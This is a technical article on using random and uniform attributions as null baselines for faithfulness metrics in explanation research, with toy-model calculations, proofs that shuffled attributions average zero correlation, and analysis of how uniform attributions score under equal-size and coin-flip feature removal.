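# Random and uniform attributions as null baselines for evaluating explanation methods

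## Attribution scores, faithfulness metrics and null baselines

In research on machine-learning explanations, a null baseline is an explanation made without any information about the model's behaviour. A researcher gives each part of the input a random number, or gives every part the same number, and scores the result in the same way as a real method's explanation. The score shows how well an explanation can do without that information, much as the placebo arm of a drug trial shows how many patients recover without the drug.

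Most of the explanations discussed here are attributions. A model takes an input with many features (the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, the entries on a loan application) and returns an output, such as the probability that the image shows a dog. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that states how much each feature contributed to that output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction. A positive number means the feature raised the output, and a negative number means the feature lowered it.

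Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such a list. Some use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly; Integrated Gradients adds up these rates along a path from a blank input to the real one. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. LIME fits a simple additive model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. The methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean an identical ordering of the features). The explanations therefore need to be evaluated, but for a large neural network there is no known correct explanation to compare them with.

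### Removing a feature

Most grading schemes rely on the same experiment, which is to take a feature away and watch the output. A toy model small enough to check by hand shows how it goes:

$$\text{output} = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 1x_4$$

Every input equals 1, so the output is 10. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output to 6, so the first feature has a removal effect of 4. The removal effects of all four features, calculated the same way, are (4, 3, 2, 1). Because this model is additive, the effect of removing several features is the sum of their separate effects. For example, removing the first two lowers the output by 7.

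In real networks, the effects of removing inputs separately rarely add up to the effect of removing them together. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs. When both inputs are 1, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing both, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

The zero in the toy calculation also hides a choice. A model with four inputs needs four numbers and has no way to accept a blank. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods that depend on removal and found a long list of substitutes for absence. Some methods insert zeros, or a default such as grey pixels. Others blur the region, average the output over values drawn from the data, or train a separate model that never had the feature. The simplest of the scoring rules in their catalogue is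 the one the toy example used:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Here $D$ is the full set of features, $u(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, and $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The reference input contains the values that replace removed features, and is (0, 0, 0, 0) for the toy model.

A bad reference input can spoil the experiment. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so setting the feature to zero adds extreme information instead of removing information. Blurring can leave too much information in place. Covert and colleagues note that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring.

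The reference input also affects the attribution. In the multiplying model, Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) when the reference is (0, 0) and (0, 1) when the reference is (1, 0). Both attributions are correct, because each compares the input with a different reference.

The choice of replacement values also affects how methods rank. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Back to the Baseline* by running more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and grading them with a deletion metric, which removes pixels in order of attributed importance and records how far the output falls. They then proved that the problem arises even for linear models, the family to which the toy model belongs. Four standard methods all reach the best possible deletion score when zeros replace the removed features, but the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it score best when random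 noise is added to the features instead. The toy model avoids this conflict only because all its inputs equal 1, which makes its gradient (4, 3, 2, 1) too. We can therefore speak of *the* correct attribution for the toy model, but not for larger models.

### Matching the model and matching expectations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Many papers had conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg give the cautionary example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

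Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They conclude that neither human ratings nor human performance can measure faithfulness. Comparing an attribution with boxes that people drew around objects in photographs does not measure faithfulness either. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an attribution that highlights the boat is unfaithful even though it matches the box.

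A faithfulness metric measures how well an explanation matches what the model does when its input changes, without relying on human opinion. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and there are proposals to generate these notices with algorithmic explanation methods. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses such notices as a case study and compares three established metrics. The first measures the squared error between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change, the second measures how far the output falls when only the highlighted features remain, and the third measures how far it falls when those features are removed. For any two of these metrics, the paper shows that there are cases where they rank the same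 two explanations in opposite orders. The score of a random or uniform attribution also depends on the metric, so a null baseline calculated for one metric can't be used for another.

Metrics that remove features also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. The toy model satisfies it, but the multiplying model does not. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment. That seems right, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative explanation would score.

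### "Baseline" and "uniform"

Terminology in this field is inconsistent, and "baseline" is among the worst cases. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

In much of the attribution literature, "baseline" means the reference input, as it does in the titles of *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and *Back to the Baseline*. Elsewhere it means a null. Sarpong and Commey use it for the reference input, but also for a null when they describe a test that deletes the supposedly most important features, retrains the model, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting features at random. Machine learning papers also commonly use "baseline" for an older method that a new one is compared with. The terms used here for these three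 meanings are "reference input", "null baseline" (or just "null") and "rival method". The distinction matters because a paper can compare its method with five baselines without testing a null.

A null attribution is a whole list of scores produced without any information about the model. The similar term "null importance" applies to a single feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses it for a feature that is irrelevant under some stated notion of relevance. If the toy model had a fifth input with a weight of zero, that input would have null importance, and a correct attribution would give it a score of zero.

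"Uniform" has two nearly opposite meanings. A uniform attribution gives every feature the same score, as in (1, 1, 1, 1). A uniform *distribution* makes every value in a range equally likely, so numbers drawn from it almost always differ. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested what they call Random Attribution on a new metric, SaCo. They drew each pixel's score from a uniform distribution, which makes it a random attribution in the terms used here.

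The ambiguous words "uniform" and "baseline" also appear together. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a "uniform baseline" is a reference image of random noise. The software toolkit Quantus lists "uniform" with "black", "white" and "mean" among its options for replacement values. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports a faithfulness metric under "black" and "uniform" perturbation baselines, which are the values that replaced the removed features. Reading the "uniform" result as a test of a constant attribution would misinterpret both words.

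### Four attributions and a correlation

Four attributions of the toy model cover the cases that matter.

| Attribution | Scores for $x_1$ to $x_4$ | What its maker knew |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (4, 3, 2, 1) | Every removal effect |
| Reversed | (1, 2, 3, 4) | Every removal effect, put in the wrong order |
| Uniform | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing |
| Random shuffle | for example (3, 4, 1, 2) | The four values, but not which feature each belongs to |

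The uniform and shuffled attributions are null baselines. The reversed attribution is the worst of the four, but it is not a null baseline because getting every feature exactly backwards takes as much knowledge as getting them all right.

Many faithfulness metrics grade a list like these by its correlation with the removal effects. The usual version is Pearson correlation. Write $a_i$ for the score of feature $i$, $e_i$ for its removal effect, and a bar for an average:

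$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}}$$

For each feature, the numerator multiplies the score's deviation from the average score by the effect's deviation from the average effect. The product is positive when both lie on the same side of their averages. The denominator divides by the spread of the scores and the spread of the effects, which cancels the units and keeps the result between −1 and 1.

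The removal effects average 2.5 and deviate from that by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The shuffled scores (3, 4, 1, 2) have the same average and deviate by 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The product of each pair of deviations is 0.75, so the four add up to a numerator of 3. The squared deviations add up to 5 in both lists, so the denominator is √(5 × 5) = 5 and the correlation is 0.6. The correct attribution has a correlation of 1 and the reversed one has −1. The correlation is undefined for the uniform attribution, because its scores have no spread and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

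Because it divides by the spread, correlation ignores the overall level and scale of the scores. RISE, one of the four methods that Picard and colleagues proved optimal, scores a feature by the average output over random inputs that retain it. If each other feature is retained half the time, RISE gives the toy model's features scores of (7, 6.5, 6, 5.5). These scores are far off as amounts, since they add up to 25 when the output is 10, but their correlation with the removal effects is 1.

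Spearman correlation uses only the order of the numbers. It replaces each number with its rank within its list, then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. An attribution of (100, 3, 2, 1) has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the removal effects, but its Pearson correlation is about 0.79 because the first score is far out of proportion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computes Spearman correlation twice, once on the absolute values of the scores and effects and once on their signed values, because a method may identify which features matter without identifying whether they raise or lower the output.

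Faithfulness correlation applies Pearson's formula to groups of features. *NObSP* (2026) defines it loosely, as the correlation between attributed importance and the actual change in the prediction when features are removed. In the form used here, the evaluator draws random sets of features of equal size, adds up the attributions in each set, and correlates those sums with the sets' removal effects. *VARSHAP* used 100 draws of six features each. The toy model has only six possible pairs, with removal effects of 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3. The shuffle's sums for the same pairs are 7, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 3, and the correlation is again 0.6.

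A shuffled attribution scored 0.6 out of 1 here by luck, so a score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the metric's expected value under a stated null, averaged over random draws. A method can fall below it, as the reversed attribution does. The ceiling is the highest value a perfect explanation could reach under the same conditions, and it can be below 1 when features interact in ways that a list of separate scores can't express. Published results often omit both, which leaves readers unable to tell how much better a method did than an uninformed attribution would have.

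## Working out what a random attribution scores on a correlation metric

We can find the baseline score for a correlation metric without running an experiment. A short argument about shuffling shows that random attributions score zero on average, whatever the model. The argument holds only under certain conditions, and we need exact definitions of the metrics to see where it relies on them.

### Three correlation metrics

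DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, keeps a catalogue of explanation metrics. It has a single entry for metrics that compare attributions with the effects of changing the input. These metrics differ mainly in how many features the evaluator changes at once.

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) removed one feature at a time, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and restored the feature before removing the next. The score, which later papers call the faithfulness estimate, is the correlation between these falls and the attributions. They used it to compare LIME and SHAP with their own networks, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the results. Removing a feature from such a network only means setting that feature's coefficient to zero, so the evaluator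 needs no reference input. For the toy model, the faithfulness estimate is the calculation already done by hand, and the shuffled attribution (3, 4, 1, 2) gets 0.6.

Faithfulness correlation, which removes several features together, comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. In symbols, the summed attribution and the removal effect of a set $S$ of $k$ features are

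$$A(S)=\sum_{i\in S} a_i, \qquad E(S)=u(D)-u(D\setminus S)$$

The score is the Pearson correlation between $A(S)$ and $E(S)$ over all sets of that size. Nobody computes it over every set for a real model, because 100 features have about 17 trillion sets of ten. Bhatt and colleagues drew sets at random and warned that the estimate may be inaccurate. Both metrics remain in use, for example in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

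The linear datamodeling score (LDS) applies the same kind of test to training data. Here the "features" are training examples, an attribution states how much each one contributed to the model's output on some test example, and removing an example means training the model again without it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, computed the score as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training set.
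2. Train five models on each subset and average their outputs on the test example.
3. For each subset, add up the attributions of the training examples in it.
4. Take the Spearman correlation between the sums and the averaged outputs across the 100 subsets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 test examples, using the same 500 models, and average the results.

LDS adds up the scores of what stays in, while faithfulness correlation adds up the scores of what comes out, but this choice doesn't affect the correlation. The sum over the retained examples is the total minus the sum over the removed ones, and the output is the full output minus the fall, so switching from one to the other changes the sign of both quantities. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) defines LDS through the removed examples, for this reason or a similar one of convenience.

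Changing from Pearson to Spearman matters in small cases. If the toy model's four features were training examples and the subsets were its six pairs, the shuffled attribution would have an LDS of 0.47 instead of 0.6. With realistic numbers of examples, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that the two versions differed by about 0.02 at most across 220 combinations of dataset, method and averaging.

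### Why shuffled scores average zero

A random attribution assigns a list of $d$ scores to the features at random, with every assignment equally likely. Drawing each score independently from one distribution is equivalent, because given the values drawn, every order of them is equally likely.

For the faithfulness estimate, write $\sigma$ for a shuffle, so that feature $i$ receives the score $a_{\sigma(i)}$. The numerator of the correlation, averaged over all $d!$ shuffles, is

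$$\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\sigma}\sum_i (a_{\sigma(i)}-\bar a)(e_i-\bar e)=\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)\left[\frac{1}{d!}\sum_\sigma (a_{\sigma(i)}-\bar a)\right]=0$$

The term in square brackets is zero because feature $i$ receives every score equally often, so its deviations from the average score cancel. The denominator is the same for every shuffle because rearranging a list does not change its spread. The average correlation is therefore exactly zero. The argument does not depend on the removal effects $e_i$, so it holds for any model and any reference input.

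Averaged over all shuffles, every set of $k$ features receives the same total attribution, $k\bar a$. This average doesn't depend on the set's removal effect, so the covariance between $A(S)$ and $E(S)$ averages zero. If the evaluator uses every set of size $k$, the spread of the sums is also the same for every shuffle, so the average correlation is again exactly zero.

With a random sample of sets, the covariance still averages exactly zero, but the spread of the sums varies a little between shuffles, so the average Pearson correlation can differ slightly from zero if the scores are skewed. If the scores come from a symmetric distribution such as the normal, the average is exactly zero, because every draw has an equally likely mirror image with the opposite correlation.

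LDS avoids this complication because it uses ranks. Any two training subsets of equal size may overlap, but each contains the same number of examples that the other lacks. A shuffle is equally likely to give either of these groups the larger total score, so each subset has an even chance of outranking any other, and its average rank is the middle one. As long as no sums tie, the spread of the ranks is fixed, so a random attribution has an expected LDS of exactly zero, even with only a few subsets.

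The toy model's four scores have only 24 possible orders, few enough to check them all. The correct order has a faithfulness correlation of 1 over pairs, and the reversed order has −1. Three orders score 0.8, one scores 0.6, four score 0.4, two score 0.2 and two score 0. Each negative value occurs as often as its positive counterpart, so the 24 correlations add up to zero. For example, the shuffle (3, 4, 1, 2) scored 0.6, and its reverse, (2, 1, 4, 3), scores −0.6.

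### Conditions on the proof

A correlation is defined only if both quantities vary, so Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness correlation only when the attributed sums and the removal effects have positive variance. A good attribution can fail this condition. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if its training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. The groups play symmetrical roles, so the Shapley value, the average contribution that SHAP also estimates, is 1/4 for each. Every pair of groups therefore has a predicted output of 1/2, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The attribution is exact, but its LDS is undefined because the predictions don't vary. The paper records such cases as undefined rather than zero, which seems right, since a zero would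 give an exact attribution the same score as a random one.

The shuffle must also assign values to features independently of the model. Suppose a researcher randomises the toy attribution only within pairs, giving the first two features the scores 4 and 3 in random order and the last two the scores 2 and 1 in random order. The four possible results all look random enough, but their correlations average 0.8 because the first two features still get the higher scores. The full shuffle also uses the model's own four values, but this is harmless because it randomises which feature gets which value.

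Finally, the evaluator should choose the sets without looking at the attribution. Suppose the evaluator instead removes the top-scored feature, then the top two, then the top three, then all four, and correlates the attributed sums with the removal effects. The reversed attribution has sums of 4, 7, 9 and 10 against effects of 1, 3, 6 and 10, a correlation of 0.93. This is close to the maximum, even though the features are ranked in reverse order, because both quantities grow with each feature removed.

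This last condition is sufficient but not necessary. SaCo, the metric on which Wu and colleagues tested random attributions, sorts pixels into equal-sized groups by their attributed scores, so its sets do depend on the attribution. It then compares the groups in pairs, adding the difference in score if the higher-scoring group also has the larger removal effect and subtracting it otherwise. Under a random attribution, either group is equally likely to have the larger effect, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average and the floor is still zero, though by a different symmetry.

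### Additive models and the size of the sets

The shuffled attribution scored 0.6 whether the evaluator removed single features or pairs. The scores match because, in an additive model, the faithfulness correlation over all sets of a given size equals the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the effects of removing single features.

To see why, let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is in the random set and 0 if it is not. Every feature has a probability $k/d$ of being in the set, which gives

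$$\operatorname{Var}(z_i)=\frac{k(d-k)}{d^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=-\frac{k(d-k)}{d^2(d-1)}\quad (i\neq j)$$

The covariance is negative because the set has a fixed number of places, and a feature that takes one leaves fewer for the rest. In an additive model $E(S)=\sum_i e_i z_i$, just as $A(S)=\sum_i a_i z_i$. Multiplying out the two sums and collecting terms gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(A(S),E(S)\big)=\frac{k(d-k)}{d(d-1)}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(e_i-\bar e)$$

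The sum on the right is the numerator of the ordinary Pearson correlation. The variances of $A(S)$ and $E(S)$ are sums of squares multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the correlation does not depend on the set size. For pairs in the toy model, the factor is (2 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 1/3. The shuffled attribution had a numerator of 3 and sums of squares of 5, so over pairs the covariance is 1, the variances are 5/3, and the correlation is 0.6.

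Chen and colleagues prove the identity in an appendix, where they write the factor in terms of the fraction of data removed. The factor also appears in survey statistics and econometrics. For example, *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) derives it for the variance of a sum over randomly selected variables.

By this identity, a score that changes with the set size shows that the model is not additive. Chen and colleagues computed the exact influence of every training example, meaning the rate at which a test prediction's loss changes with that example's weight in training, and measured the LDS of these influences. They held all other training randomness fixed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both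 removal levels. Sums of influences evidently describe the language model's response to losing data very well, but describe the classifier's response less well as more data is removed.

Random attributions score zero on average, and this result does not depend on additivity. The shuffling proof holds for arbitrary removal effects, so it applies to both of Chen and colleagues' models.

### What a zero floor is good for

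Wu and colleagues argue that an ideal faithfulness metric should give random attributions a distinctive score that marks a complete lack of information about the model. Zero works well because the sign of a score then has a meaning. With 20 pixel groups, SaCo gave ten explanation methods for image models scores from −0.02 to 0.37 on ImageNet. The scores alone show that the two methods at −0.02 and 0.005, both variants of a technique that passes the class score backwards through the network, did about as well as noise. Scores on four older metrics that remove pixels cumulatively can't be read this way. Random attributions looked comparable to the real methods on those metrics and beat some of the advanced ones, but readers can see this only because Wu and colleagues also scored random attributions.

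An attribution also gets no credit under correlation for information that applies equally to every feature. Subtracting 2.5 from each score in the shuffled attribution leaves its correlation at 0.6, but raises the mean squared difference between attributed sums and removal effects over the six pairs from 1.3 to 26.3. Nearly all of the original shuffle's advantage in squared error comes from matching the average removal effect of 2.5 per feature, which doesn't help identify the features that matter. Correlation is the wrong metric for someone who needs an attribution to predict amounts, but ignoring the average is an advantage when the question is which features the model relied on.

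The third benefit is that every example has the same zero point. Park and colleagues average LDS over 2,000 test examples, and other papers compare averages between datasets. If random attributions scored 0.1 on one example and 0.4 on another, the average would depend on the difficulty of the examples as well as the quality of the method. With correlation metrics, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for such differences, at least at the bottom of the scale.

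### What it leaves open

A single random attribution will rarely score zero. Only two of the toy model's 24 shuffles do.

Nor do equal scores above zero mean the same thing. Part of the reason is that ceilings differ between models. Let $B(S)=\sum_{i\in S} b_i$, plus a constant, be the best additive approximation to the removal effects over sets of size $k$, in the least-squares sense. What it misses has no correlation with any sum of scores, so the faithfulness correlation splits into two factors:

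$$\operatorname{corr}(A,E)=\operatorname{corr}(a,b)\times \operatorname{corr}(B,E)$$

The left factor measures the attribution, and the right factor is the ceiling, which depends only on the model, the reference input and the set size. An attribution that scores 0.4 could be perfect for a model with a ceiling of 0.4 or mediocre for an additive model. In the example with four groups of training data, every attribution with unequal scores gets exactly 0 because the ceiling is zero. Each group belongs to three pairs, two of which succeed, so knowing that a group is present doesn't help predict success.

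Real models show a milder form of the same effect. In an experiment with eight groups of training data, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* fitted a flexible kernel model to the results of training on different subsets. The model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true outputs. Reducing the same model to one Shapley value per group and adding those values gave a correlation of 0.39.

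Dividing by the ceiling can change a comparison. Chen and colleagues tested SPELL, a low-compute approximation to the exact influences, on 500 test examples with a tenth of the full computing budget. With 1% of the data removed, its LDS was 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model. These scores were 37% and 39% of what the exact influences achieved, so most of the apparent difference between the two settings came from their different ceilings.

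Training noise also lowers scores. Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs if their random seeds differ, and this scatter weakens any correlation. Vary and colleagues apply a classical formula for the Pearson version of LDS, in which $m$ is the number of models trained per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset:

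$$\text{measured score}=\frac{\text{noise-free score}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/m}}$$

They estimated a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.19 for a language model that matches questions with answers, and 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. A noise-free score of zero stays at zero in every case, but with five models per subset, a noise-free score of 0.5 would fall to about 0.39, 0.49 and 0.48 respectively. With one model per subset, the CIFAR-10 figure would drop to 0.24.

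Using few subsets has a similar effect on Spearman correlation. By the formula Vary and colleagues give, and assuming roughly normal data, a true LDS of 0.5 averages about 0.41 when the evaluator uses only four subsets. A true LDS of zero still averages zero, while set size, noise and sample size can raise or lower the average for any true score above zero.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) points out that noise can also inflate a correlation, because two measurements taken from the same training run share that run's random variation. In one of its tests, the errors of two such measurements had a correlation of 0.28. A random attribution is independent of this variation, so its score still averages zero. But a real method can score above zero from the shared variation alone if the evaluator computes its attributions from the same models that supply the outputs. Using separate training runs for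 the attributions and the outputs removes the problem.

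## Scoring a uniform attribution

Random attributions average zero on a correlation metric. A uniform attribution contains just as little information about the model, but it usually doesn't score zero. Its score is undefined if every removed set has the same size, and it can be above 0.9 if the sizes vary.

### Sets of equal size

If every feature gets the score $c$, every set of $k$ features has a summed attribution of $kc$. In the toy model with $c = 1$, all six pairs have a sum of 2. Pearson's formula therefore gives 0/0, as it did for single features, and Spearman correlation is also undefined because all six sums are tied. Changing the model or sampling more sets would not help.

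Evaluations of training-data attribution usually use subsets of equal size, so this case is common. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) present *dattri*, a software library that computes LDS on 50 subsets, each containing half of the training data. They rate nine attribution methods as similar to random, better than random or much better than random. On neural networks, three of the nine were similar to random on LDS. All nine were similar to random on a metric that removes one training example at a time. The baseline had to be random because a uniform attribution has no LDS on subsets of equal size.

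### What the software returns

The correlation functions in SciPy, a Python library, return "not a number" (NaN) for a constant list and issue a warning. NumPy and pandas also return NaN, as does the Quantus toolkit, which uses SciPy's functions to compute correlations. If one of a thousand scores is NaN, NumPy's standard mean function returns NaN, whereas pandas averages the other 999 without a warning.

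Rounding can also hide the problem by giving the uniform attribution an arbitrary score instead of a NaN. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 six times, one at a time, gives 0.6, but adding two groups of three gives 0.6000000000000001. Fast numerical libraries often add numbers in groups, so sums that should be equal can differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Spearman correlation then ranks the rounding errors. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* prevents this by treating values within $10^{-10}$ of each other as tied.

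That paper leaves correlations with a constant list undefined, but Vary and colleagues set them to zero. Their noise-corrected version of LDS estimates how much of the variation in a model's outputs comes from training noise and subtracts it. The algorithm returns 0 if the attributed sums have no variance, or if no output variance remains after the subtraction. Even a good attribution can get a 0 for the second reason, if the noise estimate happens to exceed the observed variance. In their experiments, they avoid this by always keeping at least a quarter of the observed variance. In their proofs, returning 0 in these cases keeps every estimate between −1 and 1, which limits how wrong an estimate can be.

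### Dropping cases or counting them as zero

The convention can change which method ranks higher. Suppose method A scores 0.5 on six test examples and returns a constant attribution on the other four. Method B scores 0.6 on the same six and 0.1 on the other four.

| Treatment of A's four undefined scores | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them for A only | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Count them as zero | 0.3 | 0.4 |
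| Drop those examples for both methods | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A does better than B only in the first row, where B's average includes four hard examples that A's omits. Software that skips NaNs makes this comparison by default.

There is a decent argument for scoring a constant attribution as zero. If the evaluator broke the ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, the attribution would become random, and its expected score would be zero. But recording only a zero hides the fact that the score was undefined, and even an exact attribution can be constant, as in the earlier example with four groups of training data. It seems best to record "undefined" for each such example, report how many there are, and count constant attributions as zero only when computing an average. If the model's output is constant, no attribution can have a score, and the evaluator should drop that example for every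 method.

Breaking ties by a fixed rule is worse than breaking them at random. In one experiment in the tensor-network paper, the task was to pick three of twelve groups of training data that together taught three required relations. The "cardinality" baseline predicts the outcome from the number of groups alone, and therefore gives all twelve groups equal scores. The paper breaks ties by group number, so this baseline always picked groups 1, 2 and 3. It failed in all 20 trials, but with a different numbering it might have succeeded in some. Random picks would also fail all 20 trials almost half the time, because only 8 of the 220 possible triples teach all three relations.

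### Letting the size vary

Now suppose the evaluator flips a fair coin for each feature and removes it on heads. The indicators $z_i$, which mark the features in the removed set, are then independent. Their covariance is zero instead of negative, and each has a variance of 1/4. For an additive model this gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,E)=\tfrac14\sum_i a_i e_i,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(A)=\tfrac14\sum_i a_i^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(E)=\tfrac14\sum_i e_i^2$$

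The quarters cancel, and the Pearson correlation over all sets is

$$\operatorname{corr}(A,E)=\frac{\sum_i a_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the attribution and the removal effects. It is Pearson's formula without subtracting the averages, so an attribution gets credit for information that applies equally to every feature. A biased coin gives the same result because the variance of $z_i$ cancels, whatever its value.

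For a uniform attribution of the toy model, the numerator is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the denominator is √4 × √30, so the score is 0.913. The table compares this score with those of the other attributions, using all 16 possible sets for the coin-flip columns.

| Attribution | Equal sizes, Pearson | Coin flips, Pearson | Coin flips, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One shuffle (3, 4, 1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.933 | 0.923 |
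| Uniform (1, 1, 1, 1) | undefined | 0.913 | 0.901 |
| Average of all 24 shuffles | 0 | 0.833 | 0.813 |
| Reversed (1, 2, 3, 4) | −1 | 0.667 | 0.630 |

The reversed attribution puts every feature in the wrong place but still scores 0.667. The uniform attribution scores higher than 19 of the 24 shuffles, so the uniform and random nulls give different baseline scores here. Spearman correlation lowers the scores a little but does not solve the problem.

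The scores are high because larger sets have both larger sums and larger effects. A more general formula separates this from the rest. Let $N$ be the number of features removed, $v$ the variance of each $z_i$, and $w$ the covariance between any two of them. For an additive model, and any sampling scheme that treats all features alike,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,E)=(v-w)\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(e_i-\bar e)+\operatorname{Var}(N)\,\bar a\,\bar e$$

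The first term depends on which features have high scores, and the second depends only on averages. If every set has the same size, $\operatorname{Var}(N)$ is zero and the second term disappears. With coin flips in the toy model, $\operatorname{Var}(N)$ is 1. The reversed attribution then has a first term of −1.25 and a second term of 6.25, for a covariance of 5. The sums and the effects both have a variance of 7.5, so dividing by it gives a correlation of 0.667.

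The uniform and reversed attributions score even higher when the sampling scheme varies the set size more. If the evaluator first picks a size from 0 to 4 with equal probability and then picks a set of that size, $\operatorname{Var}(N)$ doubles to 2. The uniform attribution then scores 0.968 and the reversed one 0.875.

### When the inflation is small

Under coin flips, a uniform attribution's Pearson score in an additive model is the average effect divided by the root-mean-square effect:

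$$\frac{\bar e}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 if all the effects are equal and positive, because the uniform attribution is then correct. It falls as the effects become more uneven. It is zero if the effects sum to zero, and negative if their sum is negative. In an additive model, the sum equals the output for the full input minus the output for the reference input, so an evaluator can check it in advance.

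The uniform attribution's Spearman score may not be exactly zero even when the effects sum to zero. For example, effects of (4, −3, −2, 1) give it a Pearson score of 0 but a Spearman score of 0.03.

For a shuffled attribution, the average score is the ratio above multiplied by the same ratio for the attribution's own scores. In the toy model both ratios are 0.913, so the average score is 0.833. A null with scores drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero averages zero even when the sizes vary, because positive and negative average scores are equally likely. With many features, a null with scores drawn between 0 and 1 averages about 87% of what the uniform attribution scores. A paper may report a "random baseline" of zero under coin flips because it used random numbers of both signs.

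The uniform attribution correctly predicts that removing more features from the toy model lowers the output further. Someone who wants to forecast the effect of removals of different sizes should give it credit for this, and one could argue that its score is therefore not inflated. But the prediction amounts to one fact about the model, that its features help on average, and a score of 0.913 would lead most readers to think that the attribution had found the features that matter.

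### Attributing a response to its context

Language models often answer questions using documents in the prompt. Context attribution scores parts of those documents, such as sentences or words, by how much each contributed to the response. These parts are called sources. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, adapted LDS to this task. The evaluator deletes random selections of sources from the prompt rather than examples from the training set, and the output is the probability that the model would still generate its original response. This requires no retraining, so it takes far less computation than LDS for training data. The paper's own attribution method, ContextCite, starts with similar deletions. It fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response using LASSO, which sets most of the weights to zero, and uses the weights as attribution scores. With as few as 32 deletions,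 it matched or beat the rival methods.

To fit its linear model, ContextCite draws selections uniformly from all possible subsets of the sources. This is the same as flipping a coin for each source, so the number of sources varies between selections. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also uses coin flips to train AT2, a faster method that calculates scores from the model's attention weights. However, both papers describe the selections used to compute LDS only as "randomly sampled". If coin flips produced these selections too, a uniform attribution would have a positive LDS whenever the sources helped on average, but it would have no LDS if the selections were all the same size.

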